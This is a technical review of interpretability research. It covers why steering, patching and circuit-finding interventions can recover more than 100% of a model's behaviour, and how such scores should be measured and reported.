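The steered and RL-trained models were tested under mostly the same conditions. Both answered the same 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, but the steered model answered each problem once and the RL-trained model answered it twice. With only 90 answers, the uncertainty in the steered model's accuracy is about 5 percentage points, well below its 17-point lead. The original and RL-trained models scored 0.172 and 0.433 in one sample, and 0.189 and 0.411 in another. Recovery is 164% using the first pair as the floor and reference and 185% using the second, so the overshoot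 is well supported but its exact size is uncertain.

At full strength, 24% of the steered responses reached the token limit, while all of the RL-trained model's responses finished. A response without a final answer counts as wrong, so the limit probably lowered the steered model's score.

The result is much less surprising when compared with the model's thinking mode, which would itself count as a recovery of 229%. Steering closes 75% of the gap between non-thinking and thinking accuracy. The vector moves the model towards a mode it already has, and RL moved it only part of the way there.

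### Thinking mode as the ceiling

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, ran a similar test on three hybrid models, using 120 competition problems and 16 answers per problem. They trained each model in non-thinking mode by several methods, then steered the original version at layer 20 with strengths from 0.5 to 2. The table compares each model's best steering result with its best training result, and also includes Zhu and colleagues' result. The last column uses thinking mode as the reference instead.

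| Model and study | Floor | Trained | Steered | Thinking | Recovery of the training gain | Recovery of the thinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Zhu and colleagues | 0.189 | 0.43 | 0.600 | 0.74 | 171% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, Liu and Honavar | 0.178 | 0.472 | 0.451 | 0.557 | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, Liu and Honavar | 0.160 | 0.445 | 0.422 | 0.544 | 92% | 68% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, Liu and Honavar | 0.180 | 0.436 | 0.461 | 0.584 | 110% | 70% |

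The four results are nearly the same when measured against thinking mode. Most of the difference between 171% and 93% comes from which trained model is the reference. Zhu and colleagues' training closed 44% of the gap to thinking mode, while Liu and Honavar's training of the same base model closed 78%.

The choice of reference matters just as much within one study. Liu and Honavar's best RL training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.472, training on written reasoning from elsewhere raised it to 0.417, and a method that uses the model as its own teacher raised it to 0.331. The same steered model, at 0.451, recovers 93%, 114% or 178% of the gain, depending on which of these counts as 100%. One trained version of MiniCPM scored 0.162, below the untrained model's 0.180. Measured against that version, the best steered model's recovery would be about −1,560%, although its accuracy is 28 percentage points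 higher than the untrained model's.

MiniCPM's 110% also comes from unequal conditions. Its steered responses could run to 63,488 tokens, while the trained version's were limited to 32,768. A higher limit would hardly have helped the trained version, which averaged only 8,812 tokens and almost never reached its limit. But the steered responses averaged about 26,000 tokens, so a limit of 32,768 would probably have cut many of them off. The steered model's 2.5-point lead could easily disappear under equal limits.

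Liu and Honavar also steered the trained Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy rose from 0.472 to 0.553, just below the original model's 0.557 in thinking mode, then fell to 0.537 with stronger steering. They conclude that non-thinking behaviour converges on thinking behaviour instead of passing it.

Zhu and colleagues found the same ceiling without steering vectors, by multiplying the change that RL had made to the model's weights. Tripling that change raised accuracy to 0.722, a recovery of about 221%, so it improved on RL by more than the steering vector did. No multiple they tried exceeded thinking mode's accuracy of 0.74. At five times the original change, accuracy fell to 0.417 and only 34% of responses finished.

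### Matching the dose and the length

A steering vector can overshoot because researchers choose its strength, whereas they don't directly set how far training moves the model. Zhu and colleagues found that RL shifted the model by 0.56 of the full difference between the two modes, in a slightly different direction from the one they used for steering. Steering at 0.5, the closest strength they tried, recovered 41%.

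In another experiment, the RL-trained model's values determined the strength of the intervention. While the original model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced its state along the eight dimensions in each layer that best separated the two modes, using the RL-trained model's values for the same tokens. Accuracy rose from 0.189 to 0.300, which was 50% of the gain from RL. Replacing 16 dimensions recovered 60% of the gain, while replacing eight random dimensions recovered only 10%.

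Liu and Honavar reached a similar result. They measured how far training had moved each model towards thinking mode, then subtracted that movement while the trained model answered. Across nine trained versions that had improved, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain. Adding the same movement to the untrained models changed accuracy by similar amounts. So when steering applies a shift the same size as training's, it recovers much of the training gain but doesn't exceed it.

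Comparing the models at equal response length gives nearly the same result. The RL-trained model in Zhu and colleagues' study averaged 7,200 tokens per response, which falls between the steered model's averages at strengths 0.5 and 0.75. Linear interpolation between those two results gives the steered model an accuracy of about 0.35 at that length, a recovery of 66%. The same calculation gives 73% for Liu and Honavar's Qwen3-8B and 70% for their Qwen3-4B. Training therefore produces more accuracy per token, and steered models match or exceed trained ones by writing longer responses.

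These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of dose from that of length, because a stronger dose also makes the responses longer. A better test would cap the steered responses at the trained model's length, or make the unsteered model write more. But longer responses alone don't ensure a higher score. The untrained MiniCPM writes longer non-thinking responses than its trained version (10,268 tokens compared with 8,812) but scores only 0.180, compared with 0.436. Almost a third of the untrained model's responses get stuck in repetition.

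The direction of the vector matters too. Liu and Honavar built a second vector from the tidy solution that a model writes after it has finished thinking. This vector cut Qwen3-8B's responses to about half their usual length and lowered its accuracy from 0.178 to 0.159, even though it had a larger magnitude than the main vector.

Meral and colleagues' results on image models separate the effect of dose (the vector's length) from that of direction more clearly. For human preference on SD3.5-M, the averaged vectors recovered 61% of the gain. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised this to 79%. The fitted vectors themselves recovered 91%, so a low dose accounted for more than half of the difference. For legible text, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to them kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain.

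| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger dose than training produces | With matched doses, thinking vectors recover less than 100% | More strength didn't help context grounding beyond a point |
| Extra computation | At equal length, RL-trained models beat steered ones | Long, repetitive responses score badly |
| Training on the score | Reward-trained image vectors exceed 100% where fitted ones don't | Reward-trained maths vectors stay just below full fine-tuning |
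| Weak reference | One steered model scores 93%, 114% or 178% | Doesn't explain why the vector works |
| Averaging away noise in prompts | None in these studies | Function vectors fall far below few-shot prompts |

The dose, the extra writing and the weak reference all contribute to the 171%. Training on the score doesn't, because the researchers calculated the vector from averages. They tried several strengths on the test problems, but accuracy was still rising at the highest, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of strength.

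### Side effects and differences between models

A steered model can match a trained model's accuracy while behaving differently. Liu and Honavar's steered models, at their best doses, used 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning words per point of accuracy gained as the trained models did.

An average gain can also include answers that steering made worse. In the context-grounding study, steering at strength 20 helped on 10.2% of questions and hurt on none, while at strength 25 it helped on 11.7% and hurt on 1.5%. The 40.0% recovery required a strength of 30, which changed the model's output probabilities by more than the study's safety threshold allows. The highest strength that passed every side-effect check was 20, with a recovery of 35.0%.

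Steering can make the scoring less reliable. That study checks whether the answer from the text appears in the response, but steered models often mention an answer without committing to it. Agreement between this check and an AI judge was 0.58 for steered models and 0.73 for trained models.

A related problem arises when the method that guides a model resembles the one that scores it. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guide a model's choice of words instead of changing its internal state. They report that guiding as few as 20% of the tokens lets base Qwen3 models match or beat versions with extensive further training. They trained the guide using one reward model and scored the results with another from the same family. Both may favour qualities that human readers don't, so some of the apparent advantage could come from the scoring.

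Results from one model may not carry over to another. Da Silva and colleagues tested task and function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, because the original studies had used only a few models. They tried every layer, and for function vectors they also varied the number of attention heads and the vector's strength. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Even closely related models can respond differently to the same vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* moved trained vectors between models in the same family and measured each model's accuracy gain as a percentage of its gain from its own vectors. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-trained version 94% of that gain. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for a score of −34%.

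## Can an intervention release ability that the model does not use?

Steering can push a hybrid model into its thinking mode, where it solves problems it otherwise gets wrong. Removing a component, or moving one of the model's own states to another layer, sometimes turns wrong answers into right ones. Some researchers take these results as evidence that the model had an ability it wasn't using.

A recovery score above 100% can't by itself show that an intervention released unused ability, because it may only reflect a wider margin on answers that were already right. On IOI, for example, GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, so removing L10H7 could correct at most 0.7% of its answers. Evidence of unused ability has to come from items that the model fails before the intervention and solves after it.

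### Early results

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads one at a time from a model that translates English into French. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Most of the 96 heads that process the English sentence made no significant difference when removed. Four removals lowered the score and four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24. About one test in 96 should pass the paper's 1% significance threshold by chance, so some of these gains are probably real. But they are tiny, and an average BLEU score doesn't show whether any sentence went from wrong to right.

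In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found much larger gains by simplifying a model's weights. Their method, LASER, splits a weight matrix into components ranked by strength and discards the weaker ones. They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Simplifying one matrix raised the model's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. They used 20% of the questions to choose the matrix and how much of it to discard, then measured accuracy on the other 80%.

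Where LASER corrected an answer, the original model had often given a common word such as "the" or "of". The discarded components, used alone, produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weak and strong components hold conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word. Most of the corrected facts appear rarely in GPT-J's training data.

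Part of LASER's gain may come simply from making the model answer in the expected form. A model that continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "the" isn't necessarily wrong, since it could go on to write "the French language". Giving the original model a few examples of one-word answers would test this.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They collected 202 to 595 failures from each of six models, using only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately. In this example, the model could identify John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, but it failed the combined question.

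The models' internal states suggested that they identify Lennon in early layers and Ono in later ones. Biran and colleagues argue that if the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second. In four of the six models, the answer to the first step appeared later on average in failed questions than in solved ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. They then copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position of the same prompt, so that the model processed it again. They call this back-patching. For up to 66% of a model's failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

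These models clearly had both facts. But back-patching runs some layers twice, so the altered model carries out a longer computation than the original can. The result is evidence that the original model fails to combine facts it has, but not that it had already computed the answer.

### What the search for an intervention can supply

An altered model's success shows that the original model had the ability only if the intervention itself doesn't help solve the task. The intervention can help, for example, because researchers use the right answers to choose it.

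In the 66% figure, a question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later layer and an earlier one. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, 63% of the failures would count as fixed. Real patches aren't independent, and nobody knows their chance of success, but the example shows why 66% shouldn't be compared with a baseline of zero.

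Choosing one of 496 patches separately for each question can supply up to 9 bits of information per question, enough to pick out one answer from 496. If one of 496 settings is chosen for a whole dataset, the choice supplies only 9 bits in total, far too few to encode the answers to thousands of questions. LASER's gain on held-out questions is therefore stronger evidence of unused ability than the 66%, though it is smaller.

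Held-out selection would improve the back-patching test too. Researchers could choose one pair of layers using some of the failures and test it on the rest. A fair random control would need the same search as the real intervention, so researchers should compare the best of 496 real patches with the best of 496 random ones of equal size. They could also count how often at least one patch produces a particular wrong answer of the right type, such as the spouse of a different musician.

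Even a small search can produce gains that disappear on new data. Michel and colleagues also removed all but the best head from each of the translation model's 18 attention layers, one layer at a time. On the data used to choose the heads, this raised BLEU for nine of the layers, by up to 0.24. On a new test set, keeping the same heads raised BLEU for only two of those nine, by at most 0.09, and lowered it for six.

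*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) gives some evidence against the idea that models mainly need more layers. It applies back-patching to models that read both images and text, with the best layers chosen for each model and task. When the patch was repeated up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first pass in all but one combination of model and task. The paper attributes this to states becoming increasingly unlike those the layers normally process. A single extra pass may still help by adding depth.

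Some results depend much less on the search. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) studied instructions that Qwen3 models follow in thinking mode but break in non-thinking mode, or the reverse. As the model read the prompt, a patch copied the output of one layer's attention or MLP from the successful run into the failing run. The model then wrote a new answer.

| Type of instruction | Example | Fixed by at least one patch | Share of patches that work on fixed items | Fixed by an average patch |
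|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact form | Use no commas | 52% | 78% | 41% |
| Planning | Write a set number of words | 31% | 77% | 23% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Searching for the best patch adds only 7 to 11 percentage points, so most of these successes don't come from a lucky choice of layer. But the patch may simply switch the model back to the mode that succeeded. We already knew the model had the ability, because it had followed the same instruction in its other mode.

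### Patches that bring the answer with them

A patch from another input can also contain the answer. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studies how well audio models remember sounds over several turns of a conversation. For each item a model failed, the researchers copied the last-token state from a solved item of the same class into the failed run. In two Qwen models, patching at the layer where a simple classifier worked best, or up to four layers later, fixed many failures. Patching eight layers earlier raised accuracy by at most 7 points.

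The paper concludes that recoverable sound information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. But if items in a class share an answer, a late state from a solved item may already contain it. The remaining layers would then only need to output that answer, regardless of what information the model had about the failed item. The weak effect in earlier layers also fits this explanation, because the solved run would not yet have computed its answer. Patching from an item with a different answer would help distinguish the two explanations, because if the model then gives that item's answer, the patch is supplying it.

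Some measures don't check whether the new answer is right. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) measures how strongly a patch moves a model away from its original answer. If the probability of that answer drops from 0.90 to 0.05, the patch effect is 0.85 / 0.05, or 17. The effect is strongest in the middle and late layers. A high value means the patch made the original answer much less likely, but the new answer could be just as wrong. Evidence of ability therefore also requires measuring the new answer's accuracy.

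### Do language models secretly count letters?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that language models often work out how many times a letter appears in a word and then suppress the result. They tested 12 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time, while Llama models gave the three answers about equally often.

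The models' internal states contain much more information than these answers suggest. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each letter's count from a state. On words not seen in training, the probe was more than 80% accurate in most layers at the word's last token. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model they examined at both positions, the probe's accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

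They then used the model's final conversion to logits on its earlier states to see how its answer changes from layer to layer. They measured suppression as the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the final layer widened this gap by about 9 points, the final MLP by 8 and the MLP before it by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the effect came from the final MLP, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points.

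This measurement overstates the evidence for suppression. The researchers calculated it only on prompts that the model gets wrong, where the wrong answer must end up with a higher logit than the right one. A gap between the two must therefore appear somewhere in the model, even if no component lowers the right answer's logit. A component can also widen the gap by raising only the wrong answer's logit. Activation patching provides some separate evidence of suppression, since restoring one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the logit difference 10% to 15% in the wrong direction.

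Datta and colleagues don't report fixing the models' counting, which is the main gap in the evidence. If late components hide a finished count, removing them should make the model count correctly on new words. If they only add a preference for "1", removing them might leave the model guessing. A probe learns from labelled examples how to turn a state into a number, and the model may have no way to do that itself. The study therefore shows that the models hold information about letter counts, but not that they have an unused ability to count.

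### Answers fixed and answers broken

As with steering, average accuracy can change little even when many answers are fixed and many others broken. In Senthil Kumar's study of thinking mode, turning thinking on in Qwen3-14B fixed the answers to 26 of 541 prompts and broke the answers to 29. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points, although about one prompt in ten changed between passing and failing.

These counts also show whether a gain is larger than chance would produce. If an intervention had no real effect on accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, which gives a simple test:

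z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)

A z value above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. For Qwen3-14B, z is −3 / √55, or −0.4. Thinking had a larger effect on Qwen3-1.7B, where it fixed 45 prompts and broke 64, but z is only −1.8.

### The circuit that scored 0.777

The same question arises for a circuit that answered more questions correctly than its model. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains models to perform a task with fewer connections. Each round cuts the least important connections, then trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining circuit matches the original model's output probabilities. Cut connections carry the values they take on a corrupted prompt. The method keeps a cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than 5 points and the model still predicts other text about as well as before.

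On subject–verb agreement, the circuits had a median accuracy of 0.777, compared with 0.764 for the original models. The circuits did no better than the original models on the other three tasks. The medians cover eight models with three training runs each, and every run used 1,000 test items.

The gap of 0.013, or 13 items in 1,000, could be due to chance. In an earlier, coarser version of the experiment, which treated all the heads in a layer as one component, the circuits disagreed with the original models on 5% to 26% of agreement items. At that rate, 50 to 260 answers in 1,000 would change, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of 7 to 16 items. Repeating the training three times doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the runs share the same test items.

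The paper's figures for individual models give a more complicated picture. The table calculates the original models' accuracy from their published error rates.

| Model | Original | Circuit | Circuit in the coarser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 81% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 71% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 72% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 71% | 55.5% |
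| Qwen3-0.6B | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 76% | 66.5% |

In the main version, the circuit beats the original in seven of eight models, by 4 points on average. Gains of 5 points or more are about three times what chance would typically produce, so some are probably real. But the originals' median in this table is 75%, not 76.4%, which suggests the error rates come from a different sample of items. In the coarser version, four circuits beat the original and four do worse, with an average gain of 0.6 points. Any advantage therefore depends on how the researchers divide the model into parts.

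The training doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the add-on learns to match the original model's outputs rather than the right answers. With every connection open, the trained models' accuracy differed from the originals' by a median of zero across the four tasks. Cutting connections at random doesn't explain the gains either. Random circuits, trained for longer per cut, had a median accuracy of at most 48% at every circuit size compared.

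Senthil Kumar suggests that cutting connections removes distractions. In these sentences, a noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number. In "The key to the cabinets", for example, "cabinets" can make the model more likely to predict "are". Removing that influence would let the model use the information it already has about the subject.

However, the corrupted prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", may also supply part of the answer. It changes the number of both nouns, so a cut connection that used to carry the plural "cabinets" now carries the singular "cabinet". This favours the right answer, "is", and is a hint that the original model never had. Mean ablation would remove the distracting plural without replacing it with a singular, so it would be a better test of unused ability. The circuits may do badly on that test, since two of those for completing Python documentation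 fell to 0% accuracy under mean ablation.

Recovering more than 100% didn't guarantee right answers here either. In the coarser version, GPT-2's circuit for Python documentation recovered 110% of the right answer's logit but got only 41.5% of the prompts right.

### Gains that cost something elsewhere

An intervention can fix answers on one task and make the model worse at others. Sharma and colleagues report that GPT-J's correct answers to the factual questions stayed correct as LASER discarded more components, so the gain in accuracy came with few new errors. But the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0.

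LASER raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of three models and eight datasets, but it also increased the loss in six of those 22. The largest accuracy gain was one of these six. GPT-J's accuracy at identifying a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, while its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20. The altered model ranked the right answer first more often but gave it a lower probability on average. The task has only two possible answers, so much of the gain could come from correcting a general preference for one of them. The researchers also chose a separate change for each model and task, so a model's gains on different tasks don't come from a single altered version of it.

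Condensed models lose some general ability too. With all connections open, their perplexity on Wikipedia text was a median of 9% higher than the original models', and in the worst case about 1.7 times as high. Their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 points. The method included a check for this kind of damage, which allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5%, but the check used a different set of texts.

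## How should a result above 100% be scored and reported?

A circuit that recovers 130% of a model's behaviour is better than one that recovers 90% if researchers want the parts of the model that help with a task, but worse if they want a circuit that behaves like the model, because it is 30 points away from the model's behaviour rather than 10. Mueller and colleagues point out that some studies mix these two aims. Some look for every component that affects the behaviour, helpful or harmful, but then score the circuit on performance. Others look only for helpful components but then score the circuit on how closely it matches the model.

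### CPR and CMD

Their benchmark, MIB, has a separate score for each aim. Both start from a curve that shows how faithfulness changes as the circuit grows:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the recovery score, as a fraction, of a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f(k), so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by measuring ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and joining the results with straight lines.

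Suppose one method's circuits recover 90% of the model's behaviour at every size and another's recover 130%. This simplifies real curves, which end at exactly 100% because the largest circuit is the whole model.

| Score | Circuits at 90% | Circuits at 130% | Better circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.9 | 1.3 | 130% |
| CMD | 0.1 | 0.3 | 90% |

Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind it, including unwanted behaviour.

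If both scores describe the same circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. For example, circuits that recover 243% on average must be at least 143 percentage points from 100% on average. Published results seem to break this rule, and the reason affects how to read them.

### What the 2025 shared task found

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team had especially strong CMD scores and another had the strongest CPR scores. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the measure. The evidence is thin, because the team with the strongest CPR scores covered only three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

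That team's best method averaged the importance scores from four search methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, a pair of scores that no single set of circuits could achieve. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), the entry with the strong CMD scores, explains how MIB's software builds the circuits. For CPR, it ranks connections by their signed importance scores, so those that lower the logit difference come last. For CMD, it ignores the sign, so a strongly harmful connection ranks as high as a strongly helpful one. The two scores therefore describe different circuits, so a method that does well on both hasn't found a single circuit that does well on both.

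The two rankings can give very different results. In Nikankin and colleagues' baseline for Gemma-2-2b on IOI, the circuits recovered an average of 562% of the model's behaviour (a CPR of 5.62). Including connections regardless of sign gave a CMD of 0.07, which suggests that most of the excess came from leaving out connections that oppose the right answer.

The sign of a connection's importance isn't always reliable either. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 small on IOI were helpful in some samples and harmful in others. They tried removing connections with inconsistent signs:

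| Model, on IOI | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The change improved CPR in all three models but made CMD worse in two of them, so reporting only CPR would make it look like a clear improvement.

### Separate scores for keeping and removing a circuit

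Both MIB scores keep the circuit and ablate everything else. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) proposes also scoring the effect of removing the circuit.

They use three scores. Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, as before. The second score, called kill, is the share that disappears when only the circuit is ablated:

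Kill = (intact model − model without the circuit) / (intact model − model with everything ablated)

The third score, called net, subtracts the damage to other tasks:

Net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

The IOI circuit whose removal destroyed 129% of the effect would have a kill of 1.29, but this is capped at 1 when calculating net, so a circuit gets no extra credit if removing it does more damage than ablating everything. As an invented example, suppose removing this circuit also destroyed 20% of the performance on one other task, had no effect on a second and improved a third by 10%. Net would be 1 − (0.2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.93. The improvement counts as zero, so it doesn't offset the 20% loss.

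Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine results across circuit sizes with the circuit recognition score (CRS), which counts any value above 1 as 1 and gives small circuits more weight than MIB's area scores do. In MIB, the two largest of the ten sizes (50% and 100% of the connections) make up about 65% of the score, while the four sizes up to 1% make up about 1.4%. CRS spaces the sizes on a logarithmic scale, which raises the share of those four sizes to about 39%.

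Which of two faithfulness curves scores higher can depend on how the curves are summarised. For example, of two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one rises from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots 100%.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve that overshoots |
|---|---|---|
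| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The weighting in CRS favours the early part of the curve. CRS doesn't penalise overshoot, so a circuit that recovers 130% at every size and one that recovers 500% would both get a perfect 1. A high CRS for faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit matches the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report CPR and CMD, which supply this missing information.

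### What the extra scores reveal

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested several search methods on five tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only attention heads. Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns which heads matter by ablating them in groups. The table shows the average CRS and the lowest net score across the 15 combinations of model and task. MAttr is another recent method, and EAP-IG is a fast approximation to patching each component separately.

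| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The first three methods are almost tied on faithfulness, but MAttr is well behind on kill and net. A negative net score means that removing the circuit does more damage to other tasks, on average, than to its own. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks but had a negative net score in three, because it often chose the same heads for different tasks. JuntaLearner barely outperforms the much simpler method of noising each head, though choosing its settings separately for each task raised its net score to 0.54.

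The researchers also compared MAttr and JuntaLearner on twelve combinations from MIB. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because it overshot. The published totals give an average CMD of about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A circuit that recovered none of the model's behaviour would score 1, so MAttr's circuits were, on average, almost that far from matching it. However, MAttr's faithfulness rose earlier, which gave it the higher CRS for faithfulness.

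These comparisons partly reflect how each method was trained. MAttr is trained by ablating everything outside the circuit, which is also how faithfulness is measured, and JuntaLearner is trained by ablating the circuit, which is also how kill is measured. Each does best on the score closest to its training, much as DAS does when researchers rank methods by the size of the effect.

The kill score can also miss important components that have backups. Ablating the IOI name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while ablating their backups lowered it by 0.74. When the researchers averaged over tests that held some later heads at their clean values, which limits how far backups can respond, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A low kill score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is unused. Similarly, a low net score doesn't show that a circuit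 is wrong, because several tasks may share the same heads.

### Comparing a learned direction with the whole state

A learned direction needs a different comparison, because its training can make its effect larger than anything the model produces at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Do this for the site alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use whichever effect is larger. At a complete cut, the answer is exactly 100% and needs no measurement.
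2. Divide the learned direction's effect by the whole state's effect. If the interval for this ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the direction has an effect but the whole state has no clear positive effect, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the patch with later attention weights held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on attention. One row of their published example covers the movie-review verb discussed earlier, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B:

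| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 86% | |
| Whole state | 10.2% | 9.3% to 11.0% |
| Ratio | 8.5 | 7.8 to 9.3 |
| Learned direction, attention held fixed | 9% | |

The ratio's interval is far above 1, so the second step applies. The whole state accounts for only about 10 of the 86 points, and most of the excess runs through attention.

The check takes at most five patched runs per sentence pair and no further training. Tanyel and Ayvaz have released software for it called OwnEffect. The intervals come from resampling the test pairs, with each pair kept together with its reverse because the two aren't independent.

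A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, because the whole-state measurement may include a second part of the sentence that the direction doesn't affect. The check can also underestimate a site if the model needs three or more parts of the sentence at once. It measures only the size of an effect, so a direction with a ratio of 1 could still represent the wrong concept. The check doesn't apply directly to steering, where the added vector needn't come from any particular input.

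On some benchmarks, comparing a method with copying the whole state only makes sense with different test pairs. In the shared task's other track, a new method for finding concepts identified a city's continent in Llama-3.1-8B with 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for DAS and 53% for copying the whole state. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may learn the concept instead of finding it in the model. Some of the test pairs require the city's other attributes to stay the same, and copying the whole state changes them all, so its low score doesn't show whether the new method learned the concept this way.

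### What to publish with the percentage

The easiest and most useful addition to a recovery percentage is the three scores used to calculate it. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* gives them for its 40.0% recovery, and they work out to 64, 80 and 104 answers that followed the text, out of 137. The 40.0% is therefore 16 extra answers (80 − 64) out of 40 (104 − 64). The 35.0% recovery at a lower strength is 14 out of 40, so the two results differ by only two answers, which the percentages alone don't show.

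The test items should also stay the same before and after the intervention. Counting only answers that clearly follow either the text or the model's memory can change the set of items scored, because steering can change how many answers are clear. In the paper's audit, this changed one estimated effect by a factor of four. The researchers avoided the problem by fixing the set of questions before they intervened and reporting unclear answers separately.

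Researchers also need to state the full ablation method, since different methods can give very different scores for the same circuit. The method includes the replacement values, the token positions, whether they ablated components or connections, and which components they considered. Vaidyanathan and colleagues left MLPs out of their kill and net scores on MIB because ablating only the first MLP in GPT-2 small destroyed performance on every task. If they had included that MLP, almost any circuit containing it would have had a kill score of about 1.

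With enough prompts, the confidence interval for the average can be very narrow even when scores vary widely between prompts, so researchers should also report the spread, for example with a histogram. They should also say how they decided when to stop collecting data. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added training runs where the first five had left a comparison unclear, and they warn that a significant result in those cases is weaker evidence.

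Running the patch in both directions takes little extra work and can reveal interactions that a denoising score alone would miss. For whole circuits, comparing faithfulness with kill is a similar check.

Random controls show how much effect any similar change would have. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, removed a direction related to identifying security flaws while a model analysed 59 pieces of code. This changed the model's verdict in 15 cases, while removing a random direction changed it in 5 to 11, depending on the direction. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

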